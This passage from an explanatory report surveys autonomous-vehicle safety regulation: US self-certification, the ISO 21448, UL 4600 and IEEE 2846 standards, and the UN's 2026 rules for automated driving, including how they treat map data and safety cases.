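The United States does not require equivalent federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and states can require permits, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance. Its proposed topics include work zones and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and comments are open until July 2027.

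### Industry standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a missed detection or foreseeable misuse. Developers must identify the situations that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from the known ones and produce evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A barrier missing from the map is one such hazard, because the vehicle can hit it while the software works exactly as designed. Under the standard, developers must justify their own acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't translate traffic law into code.

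UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. A developer whose argument depends on an accurate map or on obeying traffic law has to support those claims too. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance, but it lets assessors look for premises that lack evidence.

IEEE 2846, from 2022, deals with the fifth premise, that other road users stay within assumed limits. It lists the kinds of motion that a safety model should consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, but doesn't set their values. This helps make the assumptions behind a method like RSS explicit, but is of little use when a wall is missing from the map.

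### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries with other systems can use.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. The regulation alone won't allow any driverless car on the road, because individual countries issue the approvals (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

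The rules rely more on a company's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise finds no single performance threshold in the draft technical regulation. Manufacturers must describe the operating domain, and investigate and report safety problems once the vehicles are in use.

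This flexibility suits hazards that nobody foresaw, and a fixed test could become outdated or encourage developers to design for the test. However, the flexibility leaves much to the authority that reviews the safety case. The general approach does not guarantee that a developer will delete a barrier from the map and count the collisions, so an authority that wants this evidence may have to request it.

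The UN rules include simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Their treatment of maps isn't settled yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification of components/functions of the ADS relevant to compliance* summarises a proposal to state that map data and satellite positioning can count among the components relevant to approval, even if the car shares them with other systems. The European Commission's 2022 rules already require manufacturers to describe "maps and positioning" and to verify that the vehicle respects traffic rules. Their definition of operational safety also covers missed and false detections.

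The official guidance on the UN rules was still a draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In September, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision. In October, Japan proposed that the next phase of work consider end-to-end systems separately, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan noted that these systems depend less on detailed maps but make the cause of a crash harder to trace. A missing map entry can't affect a car that has no stored map, but the car's constraint layer can then check a trajectory only against live detections.
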